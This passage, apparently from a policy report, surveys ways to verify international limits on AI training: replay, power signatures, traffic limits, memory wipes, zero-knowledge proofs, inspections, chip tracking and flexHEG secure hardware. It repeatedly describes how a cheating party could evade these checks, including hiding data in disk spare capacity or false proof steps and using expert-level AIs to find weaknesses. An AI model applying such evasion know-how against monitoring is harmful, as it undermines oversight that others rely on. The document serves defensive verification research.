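The easiest way around this is for the parties to approve particular models and inference programs in advance, so that the replay computers only have to confirm a match. *Plan A*, part of the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 policy proposal, takes this approach and calls for the capacity to convert existing data centres to inference only. But the verifier has to trust the machine that does the replay, so the prover's secrets pass through equipment that a rival controls. The plan's default version shares much of this information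 anyway. A more secretive version would need a strict limit on what the replay machine could send out.

Another option is to look for signs of training with a power meter outside the chips. The thousands of chips in a training run all calculate at the same time and then all exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a way to track that cycle even when its timing drifts, and calculates how much an operator would lose by hiding it. However, some other kinds of work produce similar readings, and power use is easy to shape. In one informal test, the AI model Claude Fable trained a small neural network so that the power readings traced a fair outline of a reclining man. Power readings are therefore better used to decide when to investigate than to prove that training took place.

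### Slowing the traffic

A verifier can also make training impractical, whatever code the racks run. During ordinary training, racks exchange updates to the model's weights after every step, whereas a rack doing inference mostly exchanges text with users. *Plan A* would remove the fast network between racks and leave only the network that carries prompts and answers.

That wouldn't be enough by itself, since by a rough estimate the remaining network can still carry about a terabyte a second for each rack. The network also needs a speed limit. Text for a typical rack takes a few megabytes a second, so a limit of 10 megabytes a second should leave enough room. At that speed, an update for a model with a trillion parameters, which is one terabyte at one byte per parameter, takes about 28 hours to send. An ordinary training run has to send thousands of these updates.

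The main doubt about the limit comes from training methods that communicate much less. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained with updates compressed about 146-fold and exchanged only once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion parameters, each rack would compute for about 5 minutes and then spend roughly 45 minutes sending its results. The limit would then slow training by a factor of about ten, far less than expected from the 28-hour figure. But Covenant-72B used only 20 copies of the model working in parallel, whereas a frontier run under these limits would need thousands, and nobody has published a test at that scale.

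A treaty could benefit from much more than a tenfold slowdown. In *Plan A*'s optimistic case, only 0.1 per cent of the world's AI compute escapes monitoring. If the checks slowed training on the monitored chips tenfold, those chips would still have about a hundred times the combined training capacity of the hidden ones. A thousandfold slowdown would make the two capacities about equal, and slowing training further would achieve little.

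Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that divides the chips into small pods with limited traffic and sends each inference request to a random pod. This makes it harder to split a training job into stages, because a cheating prover can't choose which chips receive which stage. The verifier doesn't have to replay anything or analyse the traffic, so it needs no access to the prover's secrets. However, all traffic limits can restrict honest inference that needs a lot of bandwidth. A model that processes or produces video could hit a limit that a text chatbot would never reach.

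### Wiping the memory

A prover could cheat by letting each rack train by itself for days and sending the results out slowly. Memory wipes are meant to prevent this. If the verifier makes the prover erase a rack's memory every hour, and traffic is limited to 10 megabytes a second, no more than 36 gigabytes can enter or leave the rack between wipes, and each wipe deletes whatever is still there. The prover then reloads the approved model and carries on.

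Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test that checks whether the prover's memory is empty without relying on the prover's word. The prover has to fill the memory with numbers that the verifier can predict. The verifier sends a short starting value, and the prover's machine uses it to compute a long series of numbers, each a hash that depends on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. The time limit is meant to catch a prover that kept other data in one of those locations, because it would have to recompute the missing number.

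The deadline has to be too short for the prover to recompute a requested number. Amodo's test processor could do about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, so the firm arranged the series to require at least 65,536 hashes to recompute any number the verifier might request. All the machines also have to be filled at the same time, or the prover could move its data from one to another before the wipe.

The firm first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory along with an attached disk. It then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and used them to estimate the time for Nvidia's newer GB200. Overwriting a GB200 tray would take about 43 minutes without the disks. Overwriting a system with disks could take more than 24 hours, because it can have 15 terabytes of disk space and the disk in the test took an hour and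 35 minutes to write one terabyte. That disk slowed sharply after about the first 12 gigabytes.

It is less clear how much memory would escape the wipe. Amodo expects that a stripped-down operating system could get the unwiped memory below 1 gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte). That figure doesn't seem to include the spare capacity inside disks, which ordinary software can't reach. According to an outside reading of the firm's estimates, this spare capacity is about 110 terabytes for a full rack. An owner who found a way to use it could hide many copies of a large model there.

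Keeping the disks outside the racks, as *Plan A* envisages, would remove both problems. Even 43 minutes may be too slow, however. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that wipes would have to happen every few minutes to slow training substantially, unless the verifier could account for nearly all of the computing or replay could close off almost every hidden channel. When it was published, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these conditions.

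### Judging jobs by their size

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a way to rule out frontier training without looking at the code. A data centre's work is compartmentalised if the prover can divide it into separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and limited compute. The prover first commits to a frozen copy of the model and its software. Every output must then be reproducible from that copy and the job's own input.

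Inference passes this test easily. A request of a million tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, is about 2 megabytes, and the model needs little else to answer it. Training on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, takes about a million times as much input. The prover could divide the training into steps, but each step needs the updated weights from the one before, which aren't in the frozen copy. For a large model, the weights and other working data come to 10 or 20 terabytes, up to ten million times the size of the request. Inference therefore fits within limits set between these sizes, but frontier training does not.

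The method is attractive because the verifier needs to know only sizes, amounts of computing and whether the outputs match. In principle the replay could therefore run on the prover's own hardware, as long as both parties trust the hashes of the inputs and outputs. Reuter and colleagues argue that the method works even against training algorithms designed to defeat it, because a cheat would have to shrink the data that each step needs so far that several clever tricks together might still not be enough. But the argument concerns algorithms that don't exist yet, and determined people need to try to break it.

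The method also does not restrict what the prover does with permitted outputs. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by making many attempts at a task and learning from the ones that score well. Monitored chips could generate the attempts, which is ordinary inference, while a smaller hidden cluster used them to train the model. Limiting traffic into the monitored racks would help, since the prover would have to keep sending them the updated model.

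### Proof without a sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement might be that a certain answer came from running the committed model on a certain request. The verifier could then check a job without using its own machines to handle the prover's data. Cankaya treats such proofs as a possible replacement for the auditing room once they are good enough.

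In one set of experiments with tiny models, producing a proof for a single output token took more than a million times as long as generating the token. The method may still be more practical than is usually thought, because a prover that set aside 0.1 per cent of its computing could prove one token in every billion. The verifier could choose which tokens to check after the prover had committed to them all. A cheating prover could then falsify about a billion tokens on average before being caught, which at a few bytes each would allow only a few gigabytes of hidden communication.

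A model produces each token from everything that came before it. If every proof had to cover a context of 10,000 tokens, it would take about 10,000 times as much computation, and the verifier could check only one token in ten trillion. The prover could avoid this by also committing to the model's stored intermediate results, so that each step can be proved separately. However, a false step could then hide about 30 kilobytes of data. A billion false steps could hide about 30 terabytes, enough for 30 full updates of a trillion-parameter model, or more with compression.

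Newer methods may make this trade-off unnecessary. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that recent systems prove a whole generated sequence at once, so they don't repeat the work for every new token. Some older figures for the overhead are also far below a millionfold. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself should take well under a second, which puts the overhead in the thousands. Part of the difference is that the experiments with tiny models proved the chip's exact rounding, while zkLLM works with a whole-number version of the model.

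Cankaya uses zkLLM's speed to estimate how much computing an audit would need. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 100 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests were false. A model a hundred times larger would need about 1,000 GPUs, or 0.5 per cent of the fleet, for the same assurance, if the computing needed per proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests. Sampling therefore seems to make proofs of inference practical, at least in theory.

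Other problems may be harder to solve than the price. A whole-number version of a model occasionally picks a different word from the original, which gives a cheat some freedom to hide information. Most proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as how many layers it has. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets out to hide the architecture as well as the weights, and to prove the calculation that a company's servers actually run. Mistakes in earlier proof software have sometimes allowed false statements to pass, so a treaty would need software that many people had tried to break.

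*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that takes milliseconds, compared with hundreds of seconds for a full proof, but gives less certainty. The prover commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals a few that the verifier picks at random. The check assumes that different models produce recognisably different values, and it doesn't keep all of those values secret from the verifier.

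Recent governance analyses describe zero-knowledge proofs as promising but currently impractical for frontier training. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that they can work.

### How quickly a cheat gets caught

AI may advance too quickly for checks that detect cheating only months later, though such checks may suit a treaty on slower-moving technology. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers a deterrent in which other countries would destroy a cheat's data centres. If detection took several days, AI systems that improve themselves might already have pulled far ahead, or the cheat might have copied the new model and its algorithms to another site. Forethought also worries that a cheat could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the checks, and proposes that AI systems everywhere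 have safeguards to stop them helping with this.

Some checks act much faster than others. A traffic limit slows a forbidden training run from its first minute, even if nobody has noticed the run. Random replay finds a false record only after the verifier happens to sample it and the auditing room finishes rerunning the calculation. Verifiers could shorten this delay by sampling more often and installing more replay machines, but that would raise the cost. They would still have to rule out a malfunction before accusing anyone.

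## What could be working after a week, a year and five years

A mechanism's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it works across the chips that matter. For a few tools, this is only days because governments already have them. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, an online essay, imagines a US president who suddenly decides to act on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humanity. The government then has two to four weeks to reach a first deal, which allows about three months to build something better. The author expects officials to rely at first on tools they already trust, such as inspectors, satellites and spies.

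### The first weeks

Inspectors could start as soon as owners let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes the job as visiting each data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras to make sure the declared chips stay there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists remote video inspection as a fairly established method that intrudes on the owner mainly during set-up.

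A strict inspection programme would take longer to arrange than a first visit. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. The people who proposed that level say it isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Since a count can't show what the chips are computing, the simplest safeguard is to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which owners power down any hardware that inspectors can't otherwise verify, and inspectors keep checking that it stays off. As a last resort, the operator cuts power to the whole building. A machine without power can't train anything, so the verifier doesn't need to see any code. But the owner loses any permitted work the chips were doing, and a shutdown doesn't affect chips in undeclared buildings.

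Staff may know about such buildings. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could give some assurance with little preparation. The level of assurance depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

Satellites can be used to search for data centres without anyone's permission. The main sign is cooling equipment, which is harder to tell from ordinary equipment at smaller data centres.

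| H100s in the building | Power | What is visible from outside | Can satellites identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres | Usually |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Often not |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

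These limits come largely from one open-source study, in which software detected every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the limits in the table also apply only if nobody is hiding data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think satellites and the other methods can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s that a state is trying to conceal.

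Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on the rule. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H100s take about a month to do 10^25 FLOP, and 1,000 take about a month to do 10^24. The proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Satellites would be quite useful for enforcing the highest limit, since a run that large would need a million H100s for a month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the lowest limit, for which satellites would be much less useful, and also proposes monitoring any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

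Satellites will also become less useful as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 370 in three years, which would fit in four containers.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A utility can easily see a customer that draws 10 megawatts around the clock, but that customer could also be a smelter, a paper mill, a chip factory or a cryptocurrency mine, of which the United States alone has at least 137. A 0.1-megawatt site is hidden among millions of ordinary commercial customers. The records are better for deciding where to send an inspector than for identifying an AI data centre.

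### What sales records can show

Chip accounting tries to trace every chip made to whoever has it. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. The researchers attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the other 3.4 million belonged to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more work to reduce the number unaccounted for to around a million. That would limit a hidden cluster to roughly a million chips, which is still a hundred times as many as it takes to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in a month.

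Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. If the owners agreed, a hundred teams of inspectors could visit all of them in the same week. Inspecting the other 56 per cent would take longer because somebody would first have to locate it, and knowing who owns compute doesn't reveal where it is.

Trade records can reveal that chips have been diverted. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show which building the servers are in. The analysis also appeared in September 2026, long after many of the servers would have arrived.

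### Estimates for retrofits, firmware and new chips

Software can reach existing chips fastest, but only if their owners install it. In 2025, Nvidia introduced a program that can check the location and authenticity of GPUs. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reported in December 2026 that the program was running on more than 100,000 GPUs. If the true number is close to that, the program covers about half a per cent of the 20.2 million chips counted above. Nvidia has only now said it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it. The program doesn't send its data directly to Nvidia and can't find smuggled chips on its own.

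*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers two quick routes to flexHEG, the secure add-on for AI chips. The first is firmware, the low-level code built into a device. It needs no new hardware and is harder for an owner to replace than ordinary software, but it is only as secure as the chip it runs on. The second is a retrofit, which could add better hardware, though an attacker may find it easier to separate from the chip than a circuit built in at the factory.

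The table puts the published estimates on one scale.

| Time from the start of work | What could be working | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Inspections, cameras and shutdowns | Owners or their governments let inspectors in |
| 1–3 years | A secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure added to existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) | Engineers can design, build and test them without waiting for new chips |
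| 2–4 years | A complete flexHEG system, by retrofit or firmware (Petrie and Aarne) | It is easy to fit to current machines |
| 2–5 years | New chips with stronger security (Scher and Thiergart) | The time includes replacing most of the older stock |
| 3.7–7.9 years | New chips with flexHEG built in (Petrie and Aarne) | The manufacturer is working on it from the first day, and world compute keeps growing quickly |
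| Up to 5 years | Checks on rules about computing in data centres generally (Harack and colleagues) | Governments make a serious effort throughout |

Petrie and Aarne's longest estimate is 1 to 4 years to add the new circuits to all the leading chip designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. The first range is a rough guess, since Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules. The quicker routes, which they estimate at 2 to 4 years, could take as long as the slowest one if the add-on doesn't fit current machines, because everyone would have to wait for manufacturers to build it in. They suggest reducing that uncertainty by finding out how often data-centre staff need to open the machines for repairs.

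Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about a broader aim, verifying rules on data-centre computing. They judge that states couldn't do this today but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few years. Their approach needs special-purpose devices in the data centres and a secure facility that both sides have checked, but not a new generation of AI chips. These devices are still at an early stage. In June 2026 the network tap proposed by Cankaya and colleagues was only a schematic design.

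### Which stages money can shorten

A mechanism has to go through research, adversarial testing, design, manufacture and installation, and somebody has to train the inspectors who will use it. Extra money helps most with research. The estimates that Petrie and Aarne give for the main parts of flexHEG add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, which a team of 30 could supply in two or three years. The field is small enough for a budget of that size to make a large difference. The author of *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* counts fewer than 100 full-time workers on verification and thinks a crisis could increase that a hundredfold or more. (Whether this makes early work unnecessary is a matter of dispute.)

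A team of 300 wouldn't finish in three months, however, because the parts depend on one another. The secure processor needs the enclosure to protect it, the record of what the chips did needs the processor, and the checking software needs that record. Engineers can begin each part with a substitute, such as an ordinary programmable network card, but they can't test the whole system until all the parts exist.

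Adversarial testing means paying skilled people to try to break the design. A larger budget pays for more testers, but some weaknesses appear only after a product has been in use for a while. Academic teams were still publishing new physical attacks on commercial confidential computing in 2025 and 2026, and Petrie and Aarne note that some seals have reportedly failed even in nuclear verification. If testers find a serious flaw, engineers have to revise the design, so a realistic schedule includes time for a second attempt.

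Rival states also have to convince themselves that the equipment is safe. A replay centre would contain chips, memory and other parts from many companies, and any part could hide a flaw. Scher and Thiergart think building this confidence may take years of collaboration. Governments could pay for more laboratories to examine the parts, but that wouldn't make their rivals trust the results.

Extra money probably speeds up chip design less than any other stage. Nvidia has plenty of money and strong commercial reasons to hurry, yet by some accounts it still needs about three years to take a major change from design to release. A government could pay to have its circuits included in the next design, but it would still have to wait for that design to reach the factory.

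Add-on devices are easier. Scher and Thiergart estimate that mass-producing monitoring equipment such as power meters would take months to years and probably wouldn't require substantially new technology. The specification could also be looser in an emergency. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that flexHEG could be allowed to add 1 or 2 per cent to costs in normal times, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with strong support from the top. With a 20 per cent allowance, engineers can use bulkier parts and skip much of the work of reducing the device's cost.

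Installation also gets faster with more crews, particularly at the largest sites, although each owner has to allow access and perhaps pause work. Paying the roughly 470 inspectors in Shavit's sampling scheme wouldn't be a serious obstacle, but they would need to understand both AI clusters and inspection, and few arms control specialists have worked on AI so far. Inspectors could train while engineers finish the devices, provided there were prototypes to practise on.

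### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

A simple model shows how the installed base (all AI chips in use) changes once a factory starts building a mechanism into every new chip. In the model, the world's total compute starts at 1, with none of it equipped, and multiplies by *G* each year, so it is *G*^*t* after *t* years. The old chips still supply 1, so the unequipped share is 1/*G*^*t* and the equipped share is 1 − *G*^(−*t*).

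If compute doubles each year, the equipped share is 50 per cent after one year, 75 per cent after two and 87.5 per cent after three. Actual growth is faster. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the shares are 62, 85 and 94 per cent. The equipped share passes 90 per cent after about two years and five months, close to the low end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate for replacing old chips. On these figures, Scher and Thiergart's two-year minimum for new chips looks optimistic, because it would leave almost no time for design.

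The growth figures are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its sales estimates have ranges spanning about a factor of two, and delivered chips may take some time to go into service. The model also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. If companies outside the agreement supplied a tenth of new compute, the equipped share would never exceed 90 per cent.

A high share of equipped chips can also give false comfort, because the old chips still exist and may be good enough for breaking a treaty even if they are too slow for a company competing at the frontier. Suppose the unequipped stock is equivalent to 20 million H100s. If the total stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the unequipped chips will make up only 6 per cent of it after three years. But someone who gathered the equivalent of 10,000 H100s from them, or one in every 2,000, could still do a run of 10^25 FLOP in about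 a month.

The stock of unequipped chips shrinks only as they wear out or owners scrap them. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. A verifier has to find the unequipped chips still in use and retrofit them, watch them or switch them off. If the first equipped chips arrive a year later, the equipped share will rise along the same curve, but the verifier will have 52 million unequipped H100s to deal with instead of 20 million.

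Slowing the growth of compute would limit the total stock, but equipped chips would also replace older ones more slowly. At 20 per cent growth a year, only 42 per cent of compute would be equipped after three years. If chip production stopped completely, the share would stay at zero unless engineers added devices to existing machines. Retrofits would be especially important for two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, because those two include caps on chip production.

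*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI during which countries keep adding chips. As compute grows, a country that cheats in secret can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the others less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation remains possible only through month 18.9. That number depends on the example's assumptions, but it is less than the two years that Petrie and Aarne consider the minimum for a full retrofit. A pause that began before any verification devices were built could therefore end before they were ready.

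### What has to start before anyone needs it

Scher and Thiergart list six things that are likely to need work well in advance:

- secure add-ons such as flexHEG
- a data centre and computers that rival states both trust
- tracking existing chips and gathering them into fewer places
- doing the same for the supply chain that makes new ones
- chips that can do inference but are impractical for training
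- strong protection for model weights

The add-ons and the trusted data centre are on the list because engineering and testing take years. Inference-only chips are more speculative. They would take at least two years to develop and test before mass production, and Scher and Thiergart think it may be effectively impossible to make one that a capable state couldn't adapt for training. Such chips could still help a government regulate its own companies, which are usually less able and less willing to cheat than states.

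Model weights need early protection because theft is hard to reverse. If a model's weights exist in only a few guarded data centres, inspectors can in principle monitor everything it does. Once someone has copied them elsewhere, monitoring the original sites more closely won't show what the copy is doing.

Tracking chips is mostly paperwork, but it is hard to do after the fact. A seller can easily record each chip's serial number, buyer and destination on the day of sale. Three years later, the buyer may have resold the chip twice or gone out of business. Researchers can partly reconstruct the totals, as Epoch AI does from company revenues, prices and press reports, but revenue figures don't show where a particular chip went. Smuggled chips are also especially likely to be missing, since smugglers have every reason to keep them out of the records. Scher and Thiergart therefore wanted governments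 to follow the resale of H100s closely throughout 2025, before anyone had agreed on a treaty.

Governments could also make AI chips easier to inspect by concentrating them in fewer places. They could offer tax incentives or cheap shared computing to universities and start-ups that would otherwise run small clusters, and require large compute providers to report where their data centres are. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where foreign inspectors would be much less welcome.

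## Open and secret designs for verification hardware

If China agrees to fit verification devices to its AI chips and an American company makes them, China has to worry that the devices will copy its models or switch off its chips on a signal from Washington. If a Chinese company makes them, the United States has to worry that the company left a hidden way around the check. Either way, the devices will spend years in Chinese buildings, where engineers will have time to look for flaws.

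Both sides therefore have reason to inspect the device, the verifier to confirm that its reports are true and the owner to confirm that it reports nothing else. The owner's concern has already come up in practice, as China has questioned Nvidia about possible hidden functions in its chips.

### Who can look, and for how long

The makers of an open design publish enough detail for every party to inspect and test the device. The makers of a secret design withhold something a reviewer would need, such as an algorithm or the layout of the tamper sensors. Both kinds use secret keys, so having a secret key doesn't make a design secret. Whether engineers do the work before or during an emergency is a separate choice, which determines how long reviewers have to look for flaws.

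| Design | Main advantage | Main danger | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and early | Anyone can test it for years | Chips or rules change before anyone needs it | AES, a widely used encryption standard |
| Open and late | Anyone can test it, but only for weeks | Attackers and reviewers start reading on the same day | An emergency standard built from published parts, so far only a proposal |
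| Secret and early | The maker can test it for years | A rival has to take the maker's word | IBM's tamper-proof modules for cryptographic keys |
| Secret and late | Work can start without persuading outsiders | Flaws come to light once people are using it | The Clipper chip, in part |

The cryptographer Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes AES as the winner, in 2001, of an open international competition for a new standard cipher. By contrast, Petrie and Aarne found very little public information about how the defences work in four modules sold by IBM and a firm called Private Machines. All four had the highest rating under the US standard for such modules. Nobody had publicly broken them, although somebody had broken an older IBM model. A bank may be happy to rely on the rating, but a rival state would be relying on an American certificate for a device whose workings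 it can't see.

A late design that is open has a different weakness, because the devices go into data centres before anyone has had time to read the design properly. A design that is both late and secret has both weaknesses, but its appeal is that a government can begin immediately.

### flexHEG, the fullest open design

flexHEG stands for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose it as a substitute for the trusted third party that rival states lack. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work. The design puts each AI chip, or a group of them, in a sealed box with a second, much smaller processor that watches what the chip does. All the plans and code would be public.

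The small component, the guarantee processor, reads the data and instructions that go to and from the AI chip, checks them against a rule and signs a short statement of the result. For example, it might attest that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, without revealing the actual figure. It doesn't need to be fast enough to repeat all the AI chip's work, but Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 computing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip so that it can redo a random sample of the calculations. A processor that small is also much easier for outsiders to examine than a whole AI chip.

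The secure enclosure keeps the owner's tools away from both chips. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one responds automatically. For example, a sensor might measure the electrical resistance of a fine conducting track running through the enclosure's walls. Drilling through a wall changes the reading, and the device then erases its secret keys before the intruder can reach them. It could also blow thousands of tiny fuses in the AI chip, permanently disabling it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off.

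A secure enclosure is harder to build for AI chips than for a bank's security module. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving room for a probe. Chips also break down, and the enclosure has to be opened to repair or replace them. An enclosure around a whole server is quicker to design than one around each chip, but it needs opening more often, and an attacker who gets in can reach every chip inside. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now on sale, but can't estimate what doing so would cost per device.

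The third part, the interlock, deals with false readings. A monitor attached to the side of a chip reads only the signals on its wires, so an owner might feed it a recording of innocent work. The interlock sits on the only path for data into the chip, so the owner can't use the chip without sending data through it. It also encrypts the data that leaves the enclosure and controls who gets the keys, which allows the guarantee processor to identify exactly which chips are working together. The internal design of the AI chip can stay secret.

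An interlock close to the chip's core can monitor more but has to handle much more traffic. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would take computing power equal to about 11 per cent of the chip's capacity, compared with 3 per cent for the fast links between GPUs and 0.5 per cent for the slower connection to the rest of the machine. They favour putting the interlock in the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Cloud companies already replace these cards with their own versions, so an outside team might be able to supply one.

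None of this exists as a finished product. In 2024 the designers described work on a prototype that used off-the-shelf parts, cost under $5,000 and wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEG "conceptual" and recommends working in parallel on simpler mechanisms, such as offline licences and fixed groups of chips.

### Counting operations across many chips

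A meter on each chip can't show which model the computation was for. FlexHEG addresses this by having each chip that sends data to another also send a record of how much computation went into that data.

A single running total doesn't work. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B does 1,000 more and sends its result back, marked 3,000. If chip A adds that to its own 2,000 it gets 5,000, though the two chips have done only 3,000 operations between them. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a list with a separate entry for every chip:

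1. The owner switches every chip off and on again, which clears its memory. Each interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
2. As its chip works, the interlock adds the operations to its own entry.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its whole list in front.
4. The receiving interlock compares the two lists and keeps the higher figure for each chip.

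Chip B's list now has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. When the list comes back to chip A, A already has 2,000 in its own entry, so it leaves that entry unchanged and adds 1,000 for B. The total is the sum of the entries, 3,000. A finished model leaves the cluster with a signed copy of the list, and anyone who later combines two models can see which work they share. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list for a million chips is roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in a large training run.

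The chip may keep calculating while it sends a long message, and this extra work could affect the end of the message. The list therefore includes an allowance for the extra work, and the interlock stops the message if the chip exceeds that allowance.

Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle. An owner could train a model up to the limit, take it out of the cluster, and bring it back labelled as training data with a compute count of zero. To prevent this, the interlock records a hash of everything that comes in. Either an auditor vouches for the data after inspecting samples, or the owner has to show that the same hash was put on a public record some time ago. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the required wait is three months, reaching 10^27 in stages would take ten runs and more than two years. Small amounts of data can come in without explanation, but their sizes are also recorded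 so that they can't add up unnoticed.

Even then, the count covers only work that reaches the final result. If a thousand chips each try to solve a problem and only one sends its answer on, the count omits the work of the other 999. Some kinds of reinforcement learning somewhat resemble this. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) also concede in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an owner could build a large system from parts that barely communicate, each of which would look like a small model. Each interlock also needs an accurate count from its own chip.

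FLOP counting is among the easier guarantees because the devices only need to keep a short record. To check what kind of training took place, they would need a record of each operation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that for 100,000 chips, this record would grow by about a gigabyte a second, too much for every device to keep a copy. They consider automatic checking of such records the most valuable research problem in the project.

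### Rules that protect the owner

Petrie and colleagues specify in their 2024 report that the device must never "phone home", so nothing leaves it without the owner's permission and review. It works in a building with no outside connection, where staff carry updates in and signed statements out by hand. Petrie and Aarne add that a one-way link could bring in licences without letting data out. The owner can build each update from the published code, and so knows what is being installed.

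In this design, the guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it, say five governments out of seven. A single government then can't impose a new rule on everyone else's chips. The device may also require a new update every three months and stop the chip if none arrives, so that owners can't keep an old version with a known flaw.

Together, those two rules create a new danger. If an update needs five of seven signatures, any three governments can block it, and the chips stop after three months. The designers' remedy is to let an owner return at any time to a basic set of rules as a permanent fallback. These rules might, for example, limit only how many chips may work together. This protects the owner from a shutdown, but the other parties can't force a repair if somebody finds a flaw in the fallback.

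The self-destruct circuit also needs protection, because a hostile government that could trigger it remotely could instantly wreck a rival's data centres. Petrie and colleagues keep it entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that only physical tampering can set it off. Their simplest safeguard is to leave out enforcement and have the device only report. It then can't be used to shut down anyone's chips, but it also can't prevent a violation.

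### When the plans are public but the chip may differ

Published plans show what the makers say they built, but a factory could still add a hidden circuit. Petrie and Aarne offer three defences. First, inspectors can pick finished chips at random, scan them and compare them with the plans. If one chip in a hundred had an extra circuit and the scan always revealed it, 300 scans would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Second, the guarantee processor could run on an FPGA, a chip with a regular grid of circuits that the user configures after manufacture, so the factory wouldn't know which part of the grid will do the sensitive work. Third, the device could contain three guarantee processors from different makers and follow the majority, though each extra processor is another part that somebody could use for sabotage.

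A flaw can also go unrecognised in published plans. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two public American encryption standards. Open code alone therefore won't satisfy a sufficiently suspicious state. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to each other, because a choice with a hidden purpose is hard to justify over a plain alternative.

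States that can't work together could each make their own version of the hardware. All data would pass through two processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their results differed. One bloc's enclosure could sit inside the other's. Each bloc could then trust the whole device without trusting the other's half. The extra cost might be bearable if, for example, security measures rose from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

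### The Clipper chip

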